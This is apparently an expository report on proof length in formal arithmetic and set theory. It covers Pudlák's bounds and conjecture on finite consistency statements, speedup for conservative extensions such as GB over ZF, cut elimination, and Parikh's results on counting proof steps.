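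The difficulty is its size. Truth at depth d + 1 depends on truth at depth d, and a clause such as "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true" mentions truth at depth d twice. Substituting the earlier definition in both places doubles the formula at every level, so it reaches a size of about 2^n. Pudlák's remedy, taken from an unpublished construction by Robert Solovay, is to rewrite each clause so that the earlier definition occurs only once. For instance, "A is true and B is true" is equivalent to "for every z, if z is A or z is B, then z is true". Negation and "if ... then" also require keeping track of falsehood. With these changes the definition grows by a small amount at each level, and its size stays polynomial in n.

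T then has polynomial-size proofs that its axioms up to depth n are true and that its rules preserve truth up to that depth. Let ψ(x) be the statement that a formula is true if it has a proof of at most x symbols in which no formula is nested deeper than n. T proves ψ(0), and it proves that ψ(x) implies ψ(x + 1). It then derives ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on up to ψ(n) in n rounds, each of polynomial size. Since 0 = 1 is not true by the partial definition, no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1.

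Pudlák first proved the result for sequential theories with finitely many axioms. Roughly, a theory is sequential if it can code any finite sequence of objects as a single object. Even very weak fragments of arithmetic and set theory have this property. He then extended the result to theories whose axioms come from schemas of a certain form, including PA and ZF.

The upper bound also gives a shorter proof of the googolplex sentence than the exhaustive one, whose length is exponential in N. By the calculation in step 2 above, PA proves that φ follows from Con_PA(m), where m is a fixed power of N, and Con_PA(m) has a proof of length polynomial in m. So the shortest proof of φ in PA has at least N symbols and at most N^c, for some constant c.

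In 1987 Pudlák brought the two bounds much closer together. He worked in a calculus with Rosser's C-rule, which permits the step from "there is an x with φ(x)" to φ(c), where c is a new name. Later lines can then refer to c without repeating φ. This appears to shorten some proofs, but Pudlák could not show that it does. In this calculus, every proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least order n/(log n)² symbols. For finitely axiomatized sequential theories, order n symbols are enough. This upper bound does not apply directly to PA, which has no finite axiomatization. Ignoring the unknown constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 400 when n is one million.

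The linear bound comes from reducing how deeply formulas are nested. One can rearrange an n-symbol proof of a contradiction so that its formulas are nested only to a depth of order √n. The proofs needed to set up a truth definition for depth d have size of order d², which is order n when d = √n. All of these results measure proof length in symbols; Buss lists the lower bound for the number of steps as an open problem.

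### The speedup theorem for finite consistency

T + Con(T) can prove Con_T(n) in order log n symbols by substituting a numeral into its extra axiom. T alone needs at least n^ε symbols. Since n^ε is exponential in log n, the statements Con_T(n) already give an exponential speedup. Replacing n by f(n), where f grows quickly, gives a larger one, because the short proof has to describe f(n) but not write out its value.

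Let f be an increasing computable function that is provably total in T, meaning that T proves that f(n) has a value for every n. Write Con_T(f(n)) for the sentence "there is a y such that f(n) = y and Con_T(y)". Pudlák's theorem states that there is a δ > 0 such that

- every proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T has at least f(n)^δ symbols, and
- T + Con(T) has a proof of Con_T(f(n)) with order log n symbols.

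For the lower bound, let m be the value of f(n). T can prove the equation f(n) = m with a proof whose size is a power of log m. From this equation and a proof of Con_T(f(n)), T can derive Con_T(m). We already know that any proof of Con_T(m) in T needs at least m^ε symbols, and subtracting a power of log m from m^ε makes almost no difference when m is large. The proof of Con_T(f(n)) must therefore have at least m^δ symbols, for any δ slightly smaller than ε.

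For the upper bound, T + Con(T) proves that f(x) has a value for every x and that Con_T(y) holds for every y. Together these give a fixed proof that Con_T(f(x)) holds for every x. Replacing x by the numeral for n adds on the order of log n symbols.

The argument also assumes that equations f(n) = m have proofs whose size is polynomial in the length of the numerals. This excludes very little, because if f doesn't meet the condition, a larger function does. Given any program for f, let g(n) be 2 raised to the number of steps the program takes on input n. Then g is at least as large as f, since a program cannot print more binary digits than the number of steps it takes. Checking whether g(n) = y only requires running the program for about log y steps.

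The tower function shows how large the gap becomes. PA proves that a tower of every height exists, so the theorem applies with T = PA and f(n) equal to the tower of height n. The first values are

| n | tower of height n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits |

The sentence for n = 5 states that PA has no contradiction of at most 2^65,536 symbols. In PA + Con(PA), its proof differs from the proof for n = 4 only in the numeral. In PA, the lower bound on proof length rises from 65,536^δ for n = 4 to 2^(65,536δ) for n = 5.

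This report does not calculate δ for a standard formalization of PA, so these expressions do not give actual numbers. If δ were 1/10, the bound would be trivial at n = 4, about 3 symbols, but a number with 1,973 digits at n = 5. If δ were 1/100,000, the bound would still be below 2 at n = 5 and would first become large at n = 6. The theorem is asymptotic, so it guarantees that the gap eventually becomes enormous but does not specify at which n. Because the tower function grows so fast, a small δ delays this by only a step or two. Getting a definite number of symbols requires sentences like the googolplex sentence, which have the lower bound written into them.

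### How far the explicit sentences reach

For any function g that T proves total, we can choose f large enough that f(n)^δ exceeds g applied to the short proof's length for all large n. The sentences Con_T(f(n)) therefore give speedup by every function that T proves total. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem is more general because it covers every computable function and does not require the stronger theory to prove Con(T).

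Some computable functions f are total although T cannot prove that they are, and the short proof in T + Con(T) relies on a proof of totality. Adding Con(T) does not provide one, because Con(T) is a Π1 sentence. Such axioms make no further functions provably total, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. One can, however, add "f(n) has a value for every n" to the stronger theory as another axiom. The lower bound in T still holds, because it needs only the particular values of f. Every computable f therefore has an explicit list of sentences that exhibit a speedup by f, but the stronger theory now depends on f.

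The speedup is smaller, but the sentences are logically simple. The tower function is primitive recursive: a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts. When f is primitive recursive, Con_T(f(n)) states the outcome of a calculation whose length one can bound in advance. Speedup therefore occurs even among sentences that a computer could settle directly given enough time, not only among disjunctions with a consistency statement in one half.

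### A short proof that a long proof exists

Pudlák's theorem has a third part, which concerns T alone. T has a proof with order log n symbols of the sentence

Pr_T(Con_T(f(n))),

which states that Con_T(f(n)) has a proof in T. The proof whose existence it asserts has at least f(n)^δ symbols. So T can show very quickly that it proves a certain sentence, even though it cannot prove the sentence itself quickly.

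One might expect T to need its own consistency for this, but it gets by without it. The following argument about an arbitrary number y is elementary enough for T to carry out:

T proves Con_T(y) whether or not T is consistent. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence. If T is consistent, none of the finitely many texts of at most y symbols is a proof of a contradiction, and checking each of them within T gives a proof of Con_T(y).

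T therefore proves, by a single fixed proof, that Con_T(y) is provable in T for every y. T also proves that f is total, and T can verify that it proves this. Combining these facts gives a proof of Pr_T(Con_T(f(x))) for every x, and replacing x with the numeral for n adds order log n symbols.

T has no short way to infer Con_T(f(n)) from the fact that T proves it. If T had a short proof of "if Con_T(f(n)) has a proof in T, then Con_T(f(n))", modus ponens would give a short proof of Con_T(f(n)), and none exists. The shortest proof of this implication in T must therefore be about as long as the shortest proof of Con_T(f(n)). A reflection principle supplies the implication as an axiom, and adding the principle makes T stronger.

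Similar gaps occur for sentences that do not mention consistency. Pudlák cites his 1993 result with Petr Hájek and Franco Montagna about a weak fragment of arithmetic in which exponentiation is not provably total. Each sentence states only that a certain very high tower of twos exists. The fragment has short proofs that these sentences are provable, but only very long proofs of the sentences themselves.

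### Pudlák's conjecture about the next theory

Pudlák's upper bound concerns proofs in T of T's own finite consistency. T can also prove finite consistency statements about the stronger theory T + Con(T). The statement Con_{T+Con(T)}(n) says that T + Con(T) has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. T can prove it by checking every text of that length or shorter, but these proofs have exponential size. Pudlák asked in 1986 whether T has proofs of polynomial size, and he conjectures that it does not.

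Pudlák distinguishes two versions. Both concern consistent theories that contain the weak arithmetic S_2^1 and whose axioms a computer can recognize in polynomial time.

- For every such theory S there is another such theory T for which no polynomial in n bounds the size of the shortest proofs of Con_T(n) in S.
- This happens whenever T proves Con(S).

The second version implies the first, since S_2^1 + Con(S) can serve as T. This theory is consistent because S is consistent, which makes its axioms true. For Pudlák, the important part of Gödel's second theorem is that no single theory proves the consistency of all the other consistent theories, and the first version of the conjecture extends this to proofs of feasible size. He considers a theory's failure to prove its own consistency less important, since such a proof would be worthless if we already doubted that the theory was consistent.

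Joosten points out that if the first version were false, there would be a "fast consistency prover", a theory S with polynomial-size proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T in the class. S might contain only a weak arithmetic and one further assumption about propositional logic, while T might be set theory with the largest infinite cardinals anyone has proposed. It's hard to see how one could prove Con_T(n) in S for such a T except by listing all the candidate proofs and checking that none ends in 0 = 1. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, since a proof would have to rule out every shortcut. Before 1986 one could have argued much the same about proofs in T of its own finite consistency, and Pudlák's polynomial upper bound shows that the argument would have been wrong.

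Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, considers any computable list of proofs in T, one for each statement Con_{T+Con(T)}(n). Even if the proofs are short, T + Con(T) cannot prove that the list contains a proof of every such statement. T + Con(T) proves that Π1 theorems of T are true, so if it could verify the list, it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem forbids. By contrast, even S_2^1 can verify a suitable list of proofs for the finite consistency of T itself. Pudlák also states a slightly weaker conjecture, under which short proofs may exist but no algorithm constructs them in polynomial time.

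### Why nobody has proved the conjecture

A proof of either version would show that P ≠ NP. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. In coNP, the "no" answers have such certificates. Whether T is free of contradictions of at most n symbols is a coNP question when n measures its size, because a contradiction would be a certificate for "no", while "yes" has no obvious certificate.

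If NP = coNP, then true statements of this kind would have short certificates. Pudlák shows how to build a theory S that takes such statements as axioms, each padded with extra symbols that spell out its certificate. A computer can recognize these axioms quickly by checking the certificates. S would have polynomial-size proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T in the class, and the first version of the conjecture would be false. The conjecture therefore implies NP ≠ coNP. This implies P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP.

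Nobody knows whether the implication can be reversed. A propositional proof system is any quick method of checking proofs of tautologies, and it is optimal if its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of every other such system. Jan Krajíček and Pudlák proved that a fast consistency prover exists exactly when an optimal propositional proof system exists, so the first version of the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that there is no optimal system. Joosten gives a self-contained proof of this result.

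The conjecture would matter to somebody sceptical about large or infinite totalities. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, imagines a sceptic who finds "PA is consistent" meaningless but accepts that "the shortest contradiction in PA has more than n symbols" is meaningful when n is of feasible size. One could try to convince her with a proof in some weak theory that she trusts. If the conjectured lower bounds hold for that theory, any proof one can show her will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. She would then have little reason to think that searching for a contradiction in PA is pointless.

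### Stronger theories that remain easy

Pavel Hrubeš showed that a new axiom need not make finite consistency hard to prove, even though any new axiom leads to super-recursive speedup over a theory like PA. Pudlák published the argument. Let S be a finitely axiomatized sequential theory, and let T be any theory in the class that extends S. There is a true Π1 sentence that T does not prove, yet S has polynomial-size proofs of the finite consistency of S together with that sentence. Hrubeš's sentence is a variant of the one Rosser used in 1936, and it states roughly that for any proof of it in T there is a proof of its negation in S that is at most exponentially longer. Since T can be far stronger than S, even an axiom that a very strong theory cannot prove may leave S with short proofs of these finite consistency statements. This is why the second version of the conjecture requires T to prove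 Con(S), and not merely something that S does not prove.

Freund and Pakhomov found a natural example for PA, in which the new axiom is a weakened form of Con(PA). They use a computable function F that eventually exceeds every function PA proves total. (Its usual name is F_ε0, after the infinite ordinal ε0 that measures the strength of PA.) PA proves that F(n) has a value for each particular n, but it does not prove that F has a value everywhere. Let IΣ_x be the fragment of PA whose induction axioms go only up to grade x. The slow consistency statement is

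for every x, if F(x) has a value, then IΣ_x is consistent.

Slow consistency implies that every fragment is consistent, and hence Con(PA), given that F(x) always has a value. This is true, but PA does not prove that F(x) always has a value. Slow consistency is equivalent to the ordinary consistency statement for PA with the axioms listed so slowly that induction of grade n appears only at step F(n).

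Over PA, slow consistency is strictly weaker than Con(PA), but PA still does not prove it. One has to iterate slow consistency ε0 times to reach Con(PA). Freund and Pakhomov prove that PA has polynomial-size proofs of the finite consistency statements for the theory PA plus slow consistency. They first show that the small fragment IΣ_1 proves that if F(n) has a value, then no proof in this theory with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. They then show that, for each n, PA has a polynomial-size proof that F(n) has a value.

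This comes close to Pudlák's conjecture for PA without contradicting it. The first part of the argument fails if Con(PA) replaces slow consistency, because the fragment no longer proves the required implication. Freund and Pakhomov conclude that their approach cannot refute the conjecture. Their theorem shows that the increase in strength matters even for natural axioms, and that an axiom can strengthen PA considerably before the finite consistency of the resulting theory becomes hard to prove, if it ever does. They obtain the same result for a slow form of reflection, which even makes a new function provably total.

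### The conjecture in 2025 and 2026

The conjecture was still open in 2026. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) compares it with the known upper bound. A strong theory has short proofs of its own finite consistency, but it is only conjectured that its proofs of the next theory's finite consistency must be long. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, asks which true axioms φ make the finite consistency of S + φ hard for S to prove. A few of the answers depend on Pudlák's conjecture. For example, if the conjecture holds for S, then φ has this effect whenever S + φ proves Con(S).

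Monroe also shows, without assuming the conjecture, that if any true axiom has this effect, then certain axioms about Busy Beaver numbers do. The Busy Beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with k states can take before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. For any theory T and any large enough k, some k-state machine searches for a contradiction in T. A machine that has not halted after BB(k) steps never will, so an axiom giving the exact value of BB(k) reduces the consistency of T to a finite check and therefore implies Con(T). If the finite consistency of T is hard for S to prove, then so is the finite consistency of a theory with such an axiom. It follows that S lacks polynomial-size proofs of the finite consistency of some true extension of S exactly when, for all sufficiently large k, it lacks them for a weak arithmetic with exponentiation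 plus an axiom giving the value of BB(k).

This gives a standard place to look for hard examples, but it doesn't show that any exist or determine which axioms are easy and which are hard. In an earlier version of the preprint, Monroe proposed a test for finitely axiomatized sequential theories: φ is easy exactly when elementary arithmetic proves that Con(S) implies Con(S + φ). The current version refutes the test with Hrubeš's sentence, which is easy even though elementary arithmetic does not prove the implication. One direction still holds for the weaker base theory S_2^1. If S_2^1 proves the implication, then S has polynomial-size proofs of the finite consistency of S + φ.

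## Stronger tools that prove no new theorems

A conservative extension of T proves every theorem of T but no other sentences in the language of T, so Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument does not apply to it. It may still prove many new theorems in its richer vocabulary.

The theory ACA_0 is a conservative extension of PA. Like second-order arithmetic, it has variables for sets of numbers, but its comprehension principle covers only formulas that do not quantify over sets. Its induction principle is a single axiom about sets: if a set contains 0, and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x, then it contains every number.

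To see why ACA_0 is conservative over PA, suppose that PA does not prove some sentence φ about numbers. By the completeness theorem for first-order logic, some structure satisfies the axioms of PA but not φ. Add to this structure, as sets, the collections of its elements that formulas of PA define. Restricted comprehension then holds, and the induction axiom for sets follows from PA's own induction axioms. The numbers have not changed, so φ still fails, and ACA_0 does not prove φ either.

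### Why the speedup has a computable bound

Let U be a conservative extension of T, and suppose that a computer can check proofs in both theories. The following program computes a bound on the speedup. Given n, it lists every text of at most n symbols and keeps those that are proofs in U of sentences in the language of T. For each sentence proved, it searches for a proof in T. Every search ends because U is conservative over T, so each of these sentences is a theorem of T. The output g(n) is the length of the longest proof the program finds in T. So L_T(φ) ≤ g(L_U(φ)) for every theorem φ of T.

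If U is not conservative, the program never halts once n is large enough, because the list then includes a sentence that T does not prove and the search for its proof never ends. The program cannot skip such sentences, because no program can recognize them in general. For a consistent theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic, an extension with checkable proofs therefore has super-recursive speedup in symbols if it proves a new sentence in the language of T, and a computably bounded speedup if it does not.

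The program has to check proofs in U, so it must be able to recognize U's axioms. If we took every theorem of T as an axiom, the resulting theory would prove no new theorems, but each theorem would be its own one-line proof, and no computable function would bound the speedup. Kowalik (2025), in *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory*, does not require a theory to contain all its own consequences, because that would make comparing proof sizes trivial.

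The argument also depends on counting symbols rather than steps, since infinitely many proofs have at most n steps. *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture* states that some conservative extension of PA has unbounded speedup over PA.

A computable bound can still be enormous. Let f be a computable function, as fast-growing as you like, whose values T can verify with short proofs. Suppose we add all the sentences Con_T(f(n)) to T as axioms. T already proves each of them by exhaustive checking, so the set of theorems stays the same. But the new theory proves Con_T(f(n)) in one line, with order log n symbols, while T needs at least f(n)^δ symbols. Conservativeness alone therefore doesn't keep the speedup below any particular computable function. Nobody would adopt these axioms for any other purpose, though, so a more interesting question is how much the conservative extensions mathematicians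 use can shorten proofs.

### Gödel–Bernays over Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory

Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) stands to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) roughly as ACA_0 stands to PA. It adds variables for classes, which are collections of sets that may be too large to be sets themselves, and every formula that quantifies only over sets defines a class. GB proves the same sentences about sets as ZF. (In this comparison, both theories include the axiom of choice for sets.)

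Write 2_n for the tower of height n. Pudlák proved in 1986 that

- GB has a proof of Con_ZF(2_n) whose size is polynomial in n, and
- every proof of Con_ZF(2_n) in ZF has at least (2_n)^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0.

The lower bound is the one for finite consistency statements in general. The upper bound is more surprising. GB cannot prove Con(ZF), which is a sentence about sets that ZF does not prove, so it can't simply substitute 2_n into a general consistency theorem. It proves a weaker general theorem instead. There is a formula I(x) for which GB proves three things:

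1. I(0) holds.
2. If I(x) holds, so does I(x + 1).
3. If I(x) holds, so does Con_ZF(x).

Pudlák credits this to unpublished work by Solovay and mentions a similar construction by Petr Vopěnka. One way to find such a formula is to use classes as truth definitions. Let I(x) state that some class correctly records which sets satisfy each formula of set theory of nesting depth at most x. Such a class exists for depth 0. Given a class for depth x, comprehension yields one for depth x + 1, because the new class's definition refers to the given class but quantifies only over sets. GB can then derive Con_ZF(x) from a truth definition for depth x, just as T derives Con_T(n) from a partial truth definition.

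Normally one would now conclude by induction that I holds of every number, and Con(ZF) would follow. But GB has induction only for properties that define classes. The formula I begins with "there is a class", so it isn't guaranteed to define one. As far as GB can prove, the numbers satisfying I might form an initial segment that stops short of some numbers, even though it has no last element. (Logicians call such a segment a definable cut, which has nothing to do with the cut rule.)

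GB still proves I(m) for each particular number m. It could do so by starting from I(0) and applying the second property m times, but for m = 2_n this would take a tower of steps. Solovay found a much faster way. Given I, define a new formula J:

J(x): for every z, if I(z) then I(z + x).

J also holds of 0, and if it holds of x, it holds of x + 1. If J holds of x and y, it holds of x + y, since one can add first x and then y without leaving the segment. Let I_1(x) be the formula J(2^x). I_1 holds of 0 because J(1) holds. If I_1 holds of x, it holds of x + 1, because 2^(x+1) = 2^x + 2^x and J is closed under addition. Putting z = 0 in the definition of J shows that I_1(x) implies I(2^x).

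So I_1 has the same two closure properties as I, and if x is in its segment, then 2^x is in the segment of I. Repeating the construction gives I_2, I_3 and so on. To reach 2_5, GB proves I_5(1) and then derives, in turn, I_4(2), I_3(4), I_2(16), I_1(65,536) and I(2^65,536). The rewriting that keeps partial truth definitions short also works for these formulas, and it keeps the length of the whole proof polynomial in n.

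A more careful count gives order n² symbols for the GB proof. If that proof has m symbols, the shortest ZF proof is therefore at least as long as a tower whose height is of order √m. Solovay proved a matching upper bound in 1990. Any theorem about sets with a GB proof of m symbols has a ZF proof no longer than a tower whose height is of order √m. The greatest possible saving from using GB instead of ZF is therefore known up to a constant factor in the height of the tower.

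GB shortens proofs this much by proving a generalization, "ZF has no contradiction of length x, for any x in the segment". ZF has no formula that defines this segment. *truth and speedup* gives the same explanation for theories that add a truth predicate to arithmetic. Their proofs are shorter mainly because they prove a generalization that the base theory cannot.

### What lemmas save

The formulas I_1, I_2, I_3, ... occur in the short proof but not in the sentence it proves. They are lemmas, so the proof depends on the cut rule. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen showed that every theorem of first-order logic also has a proof without cuts. Apart from changes of terms, such a proof contains only formulas that occur inside the theorem. The cut rule adds no axioms or theorems to a cut-free system, but it gives the same kind of speedup.

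Pudlák shows this with a tiny theory. Its symbols are 0, successor, addition, 2^x and a predicate I. Its axioms are I(0), "if I(x) then I(x + 1)", and a few governing 0 and the three functions. Let e_n be the term that applies exponentiation n times to 0, so that e_1, ..., e_5 have the values 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The sentence to prove in pure logic is "if these axioms hold, then I(e_n) holds". With lemmas, the construction above gives a proof of size polynomial in n.

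Without lemmas, the proof has to go from 0 to e_n one number at a time. Let m be the value of e_n, and suppose that a cut-free proof uses the axiom "if I(x) then I(x + 1)" for fewer than m different numbers x. Then it does not use the axiom for some number i below m. If we interpret I(x) as "x is at most i", the axiom is false only for x = i, so every instance the proof uses is true. But I(e_n) is false, so the proof would lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A cut-free proof must therefore use at least m instances and have at least m lines. That is 65,536 lines for n = 5 and 2^65,536 for n = 6.

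An upper bound of the same shape also holds. Removing the cuts from a proof gives a proof whose length is at most a tower of height proportional to how deeply the formulas in the original proof are nested. The rearrangement behind the linear bound on Con_T(n) reduces this depth to order √n for an n-symbol proof of a sentence of fixed size, so the tower has height of order √n. The same square root appears in the comparison of GB with ZF, and Pudlák notes that the bounds there imply that the depth estimate is optimal up to a constant.

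Rohit Parikh used this gap in 1971 to study inconsistent theories in which every proof of a contradiction is too long to write down. One such theory adds to arithmetic the predicate I and its two axioms, without extending induction to I, and an axiom stating that I fails for a tower of height 2^100. This theory is inconsistent because the two axioms let one go step by step from 0 to that tower. But a proof of a contradiction short enough to write down would, even after its cuts were removed, be too short to contain all those steps. One can therefore reason in this theory for as long as is physically possible as though the numbers satisfying I had an upper bound but no largest member.

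### Mostly polynomial or tower-sized

Kowalik observes that a natural conservative extension usually either shortens proofs at most polynomially or has non-elementary speedup, meaning that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the speedup. A classical example of non-elementary speedup is ACA_0 over PA. Pudlák suggests, as a partial explanation, that non-elementary speedup seems typical where the known proofs of conservativeness use cut elimination or an equivalent theorem and nobody has found a direct translation.

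The size of the speedup depends on small differences between theories. *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) uses cut elimination to show that adding a truth predicate to a theory, with no new induction axioms, gives at most a tower-sized speedup. For PA this bound is far too high. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) shows that the speedup over PA is at most polynomial, and contrasts this sharply with base theories that have finitely many axioms. A likely reason is that one can prove each of finitely many axioms true and conclude that all are, whereas for PA's infinitely many axioms that conclusion requires more induction.

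Ramsey theory provides examples closer to ordinary mathematics. Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if every pair of natural numbers is coloured red or blue, some infinite set has all its pairs in one colour. Adding this theorem to RCA_0^*, a weak theory of computable sets that lacks induction for Σ1 formulas, yields no new theorems of a certain simple form, but it shortens some proofs of such theorems by a tower of exponentials. The chain-antichain principle, the special case for partial orders, states that every infinite partial order contains an infinite chain or an infinite set of mutually incomparable elements. Kowalik proved that this principle shortens proofs by at most a polynomial amount.

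The difference comes from finite combinatorics. One can colour the pairs from a set of about 2^(k/2) elements without creating a one-coloured subset of size k, whereas any partial order on k(k − 1) elements contains a chain or antichain of size k. Exponential growth in the finite problem makes a certain definable initial segment closed under exponentiation, which leads to tower-sized speedup, but polynomial growth does not. Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026), in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, split Ramsey's theorem into its two standard halves. A colouring is stable if, for each number x, the pairs {x, y} all have the same colour once y is large enough. The half stating that every colouring is stable on some infinite set gives tower-sized speedup, while the half that finds infinite one-coloured sets for stable colourings gives at most polynomial speedup for the same simple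 sentences.

In *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, Daoud and Pakhomov compare two natural axiomatizations of each theory. One uses a full schema, such as induction for all formulas, and the other uses only axioms of bounded quantifier depth. The full schema gives at least doubly exponential speedup, because it has short proofs of short sentences that express the validity of much longer axioms of the other system. The known decision procedures imply an upper bound on the speedup of a fixed number of iterated exponentials.

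### Instruments in Hilbert's programme

In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to justify the infinitary methods of modern mathematics from a narrow "finitary" base, which dealt only with concrete symbols and calculations on them. According to Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, many commentators take his aim to be conservativeness, meaning that finitary methods can prove every finitary statement that infinitary ("ideal") methods can. Hilbert's reason in 1928 for still using ideal methods was that they simplify and shorten proofs.

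The philosopher Michael Detlefsen used this idea to defend Hilbert. He treats ideal mathematics as an instrument and counts an ideal proof as useful only if it is simpler than every finitary proof of the same theorem and short enough for people to follow. Only the useful part of ideal mathematics then needs justification. Detlefsen argues that this part may be too weak for Gödel's incompleteness theorems to apply, which would remove one obstacle to Hilbert's plan. Proof length is one obvious way to make "useful" precise, and it lets logicians test the defence.

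The usual formal stand-in for finitary mathematics is primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). It has a symbol for every primitive recursive function, and its proofs use equations, without quantifiers. The theory IΣ1 adds quantifiers and allows induction for Σ1 formulas, which state that some number has a checkable property. IΣ1 is conservative over PRA, but Caldon and Ignjatović (2005) showed in *On mathematical instrumentalism* that it has super-exponential speedup over PRA. The result goes back to Ignjatović's doctoral thesis, *Fragments of First and Second-Order Arithmetic and Length of Proofs* (1990), where the non-elementary gap already appears for equations without variables, which only give the result of a calculation.

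This supports instrumentalism, because quantifiers over an infinite domain can shorten proofs enormously without making any new equations provable. The tower function is also primitive recursive, so a finitist can accept that translating the short proofs back eventually ends, even though nobody could carry it out.

But Caldon and Ignjatović also found that theories formalizing much more powerful principles have only polynomial speedup over IΣ1. These include RCA_0, which adds computable sets of numbers, and WKL_0, which also asserts that every infinite tree of 0–1 sequences has an infinite branch. Both theories deal with infinite sets, the kind of ideal object Hilbert most wanted to keep, yet they make proofs hardly any shorter than Σ1 induction already does. Ignjatović concluded in his thesis that certain forms of instrumentalism are untenable, and Zach calls the results negative on the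 whole. ACA_0 greatly shortens proofs compared with PA, but the instrumentalist cannot rely on it because it proves the consistency of PRA and so is not conservative over PRA.

The reply works against a defence based on length alone, but a polynomial saving isn't always negligible to a person. If a cubic bound were attained, a proof of 1,000 symbols in WKL_0 would correspond to one of a billion symbols in IΣ1. An ideal proof may also be easier to find or understand than a finitary proof of about the same size, and symbol counts don't measure either advantage.

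## Counting steps instead of symbols: Buss's proof of Gödel's claim

When proof length is measured in symbols, most proofs of speedup rely at some point on a search through finitely many texts. Gödel instead counted steps, meaning the formulas in a proof. This rules out the search, because infinitely many formulas can have proofs with the same number of steps. For example, φ → φ takes the same number of steps for every φ, however long. But counting steps also allows a stronger result, because the speedup can then be unbounded, which is impossible when counting symbols.

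Gödel's printed definition measures a proof's length by the number of formulas, and later writers, including Buss, have followed it. But Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, reports that the logician Georg Kreisel told him Gödel had meant the number of symbols.

With steps as the measure, Gödel's claim is false for some axiomatizations of arithmetic. Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, gives an example that uses a method of William Craig's. Write S^m 0 for a 0 with m copies of S in front. Whenever m is the code number of a proof of A in PA, adopt the axiom

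A ∧ (S^m 0 = S^m 0).

A computer can recognize these axioms by counting the S's and checking the proof coded by that number. The new system has the same theorems as PA, but each theorem A has a three-line proof: the axiom, the tautology that a conjunction implies its first half, and A by modus ponens. No stronger theory can have unbounded speedup over this padded version of PA.

Parikh's 1973 paper excludes such cases by considering only schematic systems, which have a finite list of patterns for axioms and rules. A pattern may have a side condition, for instance that a certain variable does not occur free in a certain formula. The usual Hilbert-style calculi are all schematic.

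### What a proof with few steps can contain

Parikh's main tool is the skeleton of a proof. It records which pattern produced each line and which earlier lines a rule used, but leaves out the formulas. A schematic system has only finitely many skeletons with k steps, so Parikh can work with these instead of the infinitely many proofs.

Here is a skeleton with three steps:

1. an instance of P → (Q → P)
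2. another instance of P → (Q → P)
3. modus ponens, applied to lines 1 and 2, with line 1 as the implication

Write line 2 as C → (D → C). For modus ponens to apply, the left side of line 1 must be the whole of line 2. So P in line 1 is C → (D → C), and line 3 has to be

Q → (C → (D → C)).

A sentence has a proof with this skeleton exactly when it has this form. The matching procedure, called unification, finds the most general formulas that fit together in the required way, and every actual proof with the skeleton comes from filling in their letters.

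The letters can stand for formulas of any size. But a letter that appears in the last line stands for a part of the theorem, and if a letter has dropped out by the last line, one can replace it with something trivial such as 0 = 0. Krajíček made this precise. For every schematic system there is a constant c such that a theorem B with a k-step proof also has a k-step proof in which no formula is nested deeper than

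c·k + (the depth of B).

Depth here counts connectives and quantifiers and ignores terms.

The depth bound alone gives lower bounds on the number of steps. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a strengthened finite form of Ramsey's theorem, PH(k), where k is the size of the sets being coloured. PA proves PH(k) for each particular k, but not the statement for all k. Paris showed that induction axioms up to grade k are not enough to prove PH(k), so every proof of it in PA contains a formula nested deeper than k. By the depth bound, the number of steps in such a proof is at least a fixed fraction of k. Krajíček also shows that a fixed multiple of k steps is enough.

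Second-order arithmetic proves the statement for all k at once, and each PH(k) then follows in a fixed number of steps. So Z_1 has unbounded speedup over PA in steps, even if the language has + and · as function symbols. This result is less general than Gödel's claim because it covers only the first two theories in the hierarchy. The sentences PH(k) are also more complex than Π1, since each has the form "for all numbers there is a number such that ...".

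### Why unary function symbols are easier

To say more about sentences that contain large numerals, we also have to control the terms in a proof. Parikh did this for PA*, a version of PA that has 0 and S but treats addition and multiplication as relations. Every term in PA* is a string of S's followed by 0 or a variable. Substituting a term with b copies of S for the variable in a term with a copies gives a term with a + b copies. The conditions that a skeleton imposes on terms therefore become linear equations in the numbers of S's.

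Presburger arithmetic, the decidable theory of addition, can express such equations. Parikh used this to prove the following theorem:

If there is a k such that PA* proves A(S^n 0) in at most k steps for every n, then PA* proves that A(x) holds for every x.

In outline, the proof goes like this.

1. For each skeleton with at most k steps, some formula of Presburger arithmetic holds of n exactly when A(S^n 0) has a proof with that skeleton. Joining these finitely many formulas with "or" gives a formula B(n) equivalent to "A(S^n 0) has a proof of at most k steps".

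2. By hypothesis B(n) holds for every n. Presburger arithmetic is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, so it proves "for every x, B(x)". PA* therefore proves this too.

3. The depth bound limits the formulas these proofs need to contain. PA* can define truth for formulas of limited depth and prove that whatever follows by a proof within that limit is true. It concludes that A(x) holds for every x.

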